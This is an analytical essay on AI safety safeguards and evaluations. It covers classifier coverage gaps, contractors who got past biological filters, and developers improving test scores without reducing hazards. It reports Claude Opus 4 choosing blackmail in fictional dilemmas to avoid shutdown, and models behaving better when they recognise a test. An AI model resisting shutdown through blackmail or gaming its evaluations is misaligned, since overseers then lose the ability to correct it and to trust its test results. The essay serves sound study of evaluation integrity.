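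This arrangement is commercially hard to improve on with data filtering. The company trains one model, sells a restricted version to everyone, and sells the full capability to customers it trusts. Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception because Anthropic tried to reduce its hacking skills during training, though the company described this as an experiment.

The restrictions seem fairly strong. Anthropic concluded from tests of the first Fable and Mythos models that breaking their cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. In a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found only one misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. The Indian Express describes this case as a large, hidden effort to copy a model's abilities into another system. The low count is encouraging, but these models were available for only part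 of the period, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

Restricting a capability also inconveniences legitimate users. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them objected in June 2026 that Fable 5 was quietly downgrading restricted requests, and that Anthropic changed its approach. When Anthropic extended its ASL-3 filters to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it advised customers who didn't need biology or chemistry to avoid those subjects in their prompts. Customers whose requests were wrongly blocked could switch to the older Claude Sonnet 4, which had different safeguards. These problems matter when choosing between safeguards and filtering training data, but a company can adjust a classifier within days if customers complain, which is faster than it can restore missing training data.

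A model with safeguards still has the capability they restrict. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* in August 2026, after incidents in which models running with reduced cyber safeguards in outside organisations' test environments reached real computer systems. The company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models in this way to commit to a set of precautions.

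A thief who stole a model's weights would get its full capability. The blogger thezvi (2026) criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* for still protecting its weights only at the ASL-3 level, which doesn't cover attacks by states, even though the company now has an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. If Anthropic keeps training models faster than it improves its defences, the security it prepared early for Opus 4 will have to protect much more dangerous models.

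### A weapons filter that was off for eleven months

Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 Risk Report that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered all the traffic they should have. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the gap affected the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers for use in training. The classifiers screened none of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

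Contractors could use the model without the classifiers because a setting intended only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations. The ASL-3 plan allowed customers such access only after careful vetting and with continued monitoring, and the contractors' access met neither condition. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about.

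After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message that people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate adversarial testing | 378 |
| Other contractor conversations | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining conversations and a random sample of 30 from adversarial testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have been dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also acknowledged that finding this gap makes it more likely that similar ones exist.

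A different failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed off the access the same day.

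This looks like an operating failure rather than a pretence, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic knew the safeguards were off while telling the public they were on. The classifiers were real, the failure had a specific technical cause, and the company disclosed it. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low. Nearly all of this evidence, however, comes from Anthropic itself. The Next Web noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can now demand an outside review of these reports, had not asked for one.

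For the 50,000 contractors, though, the effect was the same as if Anthropic had never built the filter. The company had prepared for more than seven months, tested the classifiers against skilled attackers and published a detailed argument that they met its standard, but it had not checked that they were running everywhere. A requirement that developers show their safeguards work can miss this kind of failure unless someone also tests each way people reach the model.

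Leaving the hazardous material out of training would have given some protection here, because a wrong setting can't expose knowledge the model lacks. But data filters can also fail unnoticed. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that it accidentally trained several generations of models on transcripts from its own research on AI deception because it had misconfigured the filters and nobody noticed. Anthropic could fix the classifiers in April 2026 by correcting a setting, but the affected models had already learned from the transcripts.

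## Changes that improve the test result but not safety

Anthropic's classifiers missed millions of conversations because nobody had checked that they were turned on everywhere. A precaution can also work as planned and still leave a model about as dangerous, because the developer designed it for the evaluation instead of the hazard. In the worked example of deterrence, an open-weight developer preferred such a cosmetic response when it only half believed in the gate. Car makers behaved similarly when governments taxed cars based on official emissions ratings. AI developers can end up with a cosmetic response in four ways, most of which don't require an intent to deceive.

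| Route | How the result improves | Does it take intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing only what a known test covers | The model fails the test's questions but can answer others on the same hazard | No. A public test may be the clearest definition of the hazard available |
| Training on cases like the test | The model behaves well in those situations only | No. The developer may expect the lesson to carry over |
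| Influencing the threshold or the finding | The same model counts as less dangerous | No. Staff can read unclear evidence too hopefully |
| Presenting routine data cleaning as a safety measure | The developer looks more careful than it was | Usually. The developer knows why it cleaned the data |

### Removing what the test covers

A developer that expected the public WMDP test could look up the subjects of its 1,273 biology questions and remove only the documents on those subjects from its training data. The model would get a low score, but it would still help someone who wanted to use a virus that the benchmark leaves out.

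Even careful researchers have reasons to start with a benchmark's own materials. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of hazardous terms from 24,453 documents that the benchmark's creators share with registered users. They used the same documents for their fine-tuning attack and to write their open-book questions. Their filter removed far more than the benchmark required, so it wasn't cosmetic. But many of their measurements draw on this one collection, which makes them weaker evidence about hazards outside it.

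Part of an improvement on WMDP can also come from questions that don't measure knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models the four possible answers without the question. All three picked the right answer to 405 of the biology questions. The next table separates these shortcut questions from the rest.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
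| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The stronger filter looks slightly better than the weaker one on the full benchmark, but it is no better on the questions that require knowledge. More than half of its effect on the total score came from shortcut questions, which make up less than a third of the benchmark. Both filters did remove real knowledge, since they roughly halved the margin over guessing on the other questions. But a developer that chose between them by total score could, in good faith, discard more data without gaining any safety.

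### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic has documented this kind of change in its own models. In 2025, it tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's short account of how it then tried to fix the problem.

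In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained against the test, which they call the obvious first step. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model had not taken the unethical option. In a second version, they told the model to think carefully about ethics while it wrote its responses, then deleted that instruction before training on them. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

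| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, model resists and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour on those tests, but it did not improve results on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

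Anthropic had used these dilemmas in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test. That score is weaker evidence of safety for Haiku 4.5, which was trained on similar cases, than for later models that were not.

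The training in the last row of the table did improve results on the separate audit as well as on the original tests. It used conversations in which a user, not the AI, could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave advice. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour on the tests was 19%.

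Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the material wasn't written around the test scenarios. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

The better training, which used advice conversations, matched the result of the largest set of dilemmas with one twenty-eighth of the text. So a cosmetic change doesn't always take the fewest resources, as it did in the worked example of deterrence. But finding the better training took many rounds of experiments, and a company facing a deadline might stop at the first method that passes.

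The study shows that training on test-like cases can improve a model's score without an equal improvement in the behaviour the score is meant to measure. It doesn't show that companies train this way because they expect a test to decide whether they can release a model. These tests measured how a model behaves, not whether it knows how to make a weapon, and Anthropic's release rules did not depend on the blackmail score. Kutasov and colleagues also don't fully understand why some kinds of training carry over better than others, and they experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models.

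### Pressure on the finding

A company can also get a better result by interpreting the evidence differently or moving the threshold. The temptation is greatest when a bad finding would hurt the company most. Karnofsky describes strong pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the abilities named in the higher thresholds of the old Responsible Scaling Policy, or that its safeguards would be strong enough in time. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down, which Karnofsky thought could do Anthropic extreme damage with little benefit to the public.

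He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. His description of the pressure is fairly credible because it doesn't flatter his employer, although it also supported the policy change he was leading. His view that the pressure did no harm is harder to rely on, because outsiders haven't seen all the evidence behind these decisions, and people under pressure to reach a conclusion may not notice how the pressure affects them.

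Williams and Freund describe the same incentive not to declare the higher thresholds, and warn that it could mislead the public about the risk. They add that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then used the old policy's exception for careless rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot.

This complicates the deterrence formula, in which the loss from failing and the chance of detection are independent. Suppose doubling L from 30 to 60 made staff so reluctant to report a hazard that P(detects) fell from 0.8 to 0.4. The expected loss would stay the same, and the evaluation would be less informative. By contrast, Anthropic could easily admit its doubts about Claude Opus 4, because its safeguards were ready and the admission didn't stop the release. A severe penalty therefore works better if someone other than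 the developer decides whether the model has failed.

An AI developer may set the safety thresholds for its own models, so it can change a test's result without changing the model. Anthropic's old policy required it to explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic now has fewer duties for a model between the two levels, though the model is no safer. Anthropic made the change openly, and its Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground, so this isn't evidence of manipulation.

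Anthropic's remedy was to stop requiring a pause when a Risk Report finds high risk. Karnofsky expects this to make it easier for the company to be honest in its reports. But the change also makes a pause less likely when the risk is high. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, since it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires an outside review of a report only if the model is extremely capable and the company has redacted a significant part of the report.

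Comparing scores won't reveal this kind of pressure, because the scores may be accurate. Someone independent has to read the underlying evidence. The EU code of practice makes this somewhat easier by requiring signatories to give regulators at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

### Routine cleaning described as safety work

Developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages from their training data because cleaner data makes a better model. O'Brien and colleagues started with web pages that other researchers had already cleaned. The model they trained on those pages without a safety filter answered 52.8% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. A company could train on similar data, truthfully announce that it had filtered out harmful or low-quality content, and leave the impression that it had removed knowledge about weapons.

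By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it judged the result. Outsiders therefore had no way to check the filtering, though this doesn't show that any developer was misleading the public.

A misleading description can be an honest mistake. A filter meant to improve quality may happen to remove some hazardous text, and the person who writes the announcement may not know why the engineers built the filter. The remedy in either case is to publish a comparison like Moonshot's.

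### How to detect a cosmetic change

An evaluator can look for a gap between the test that the developer expected and the danger that the test represents. This takes four measurements, each on both the altered model and a comparison model without the alteration:

1. Run the announced test.
2. Run tasks on the same hazard that the developer has not seen, preferably in another format.
3. Repeat the unseen tasks with a search tool.
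4. Train both models further on the same relevant text, then repeat the unseen tasks.

Suppose two developers start with identical models and expect a test on dangerous viruses. One removes only the subjects on the published question list, and the other removes the whole field. The numbers below are invented and give the percentage of tasks each model completes.

| Measurement | Unaltered model | Narrow removal | Broad removal |
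|---|---|---|---|
| Announced test | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Unseen tasks | 60 | 55 | 35 |
| Unseen tasks with search | 70 | 68 | 55 |
| Unseen tasks after further training | 72 | 71 | 50 |

Both developers halve their score on the announced test, a fall of 30 points. On the unseen tasks, the narrow removal lowers the score by 5 points and the broad removal lowers it by 25. With 100 tasks in each set, a 5-point fall could easily be chance, so the evaluator has no good evidence that the narrow removal had any effect beyond the published list.

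When the model has a search tool, the narrow removal makes a difference of only 2 points, and the broad removal 15 points. A small difference doesn't prove that a change was cosmetic, because a model filtered in good faith can still use a passage it finds online. It does indicate that little protection remains when the user has internet access.

After further training, the differences are 1 point and 22 points. If a small amount of training restores an ability, the developer probably suppressed the ability without removing it. The evaluator has to choose the amount carefully, because enough training would teach any model the subject and hide a real difference.

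A model may also score badly because it isn't used to the test's format. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with hazardous terms. Both models gained about 2 points on the WMDP questions that require knowledge, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore didn't explain the filter's effect.

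The test format can also make a safeguard look better than it is. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added false information about biological threats to a filtered model's training data. This seemed to slow attackers slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it was more likely to raise scores for hazardous knowledge than to lower them. A developer that used only the multiple-choice test might have adopted a safeguard that made its model less safe.

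The unseen tasks in tests of behaviour should also look like ordinary work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers have built coding tests that several Claude and GPT models could distinguish from real use only slightly better than by guessing.

For a frontier model, the comparison model is the hardest requirement to meet. Without one, an evaluator could give the same two sets of tasks to other companies' models. If those models score about the same on both sets, but one developer's model scores far lower on the announced set than on the other, that developer probably prepared for the test. The gap would not show how much danger the change removed.

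### Results before and after safeguards

A model can fail a hazardous task because it can't do it or because it refuses. If a developer publishes only the results for the finished product, readers can't tell which. Suppose one model completes 60% of hazardous tasks without safeguards and 2% with them, while another completes 3% without and 2% with. Both would have a published score of 2%, but the first would become dangerous as soon as someone stole its weights or found a reliable jailbreak.

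Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should therefore report both results. The combinations lead to different decisions:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to offer as a service or to publish the weights |
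| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | May be safe as a restricted service with strong security, but not with open weights |
| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form yet |

The result without safeguards is more useful for judging a data filter because refusals don't affect it, but only the result with safeguards would reveal classifiers that don't work. A company that may choose which result to publish can pick whichever looks better.

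When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice in early 2025, OpenAI's report on its o1 model was the best example of publishing test results both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards, although customers could fine-tune two versions of it on any data they chose. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not report results with safeguards. Meta summarised its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence that didn't specify which version it had tested. The EU code of practice has since required signatories to compare a model's risk with safeguards to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities.

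A result labelled "without safeguards" can be misleading. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models that were supposed to have no guardrails still refused some requests, so their scores may have understated their abilities. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing a version that complies with every request it is able to fulfil. They also suggest that, if the details are too dangerous to publish, companies publish whether the model crossed each threshold and give the full results to government bodies.

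### When a narrow change still helps

Some changes that look cosmetic are worth making. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a model's weakness to one jailbreak. Fixing that jailbreak blocks an attack that people could have used, even if the model is no more resistant to others. Similarly, car makers that strengthened only the driver's side still protected drivers. How much a narrow change helps depends on how easily attackers can find another method that works, and nobody has measured this well for AI models.

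Precautions that a company takes partly for appearances can also become useful habits. Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards, says that gathering the information in one place helped staff understand their biggest remaining weaknesses much better. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues report that after the blackmail tests, Anthropic now routinely looks for the cause of a problem and checks its fixes against an evaluation it has kept out of training.

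Both examples come from Anthropic staff, and the people involved in both wanted the work to succeed. Karnofsky is much less hopeful about a company that makes safety commitments only to look good. He expects such commitments to have little or no effect, and expects the company to abandon them when they become burdensome. No comparable account exists of a company that made a commitment for show and later took it seriously in practice.
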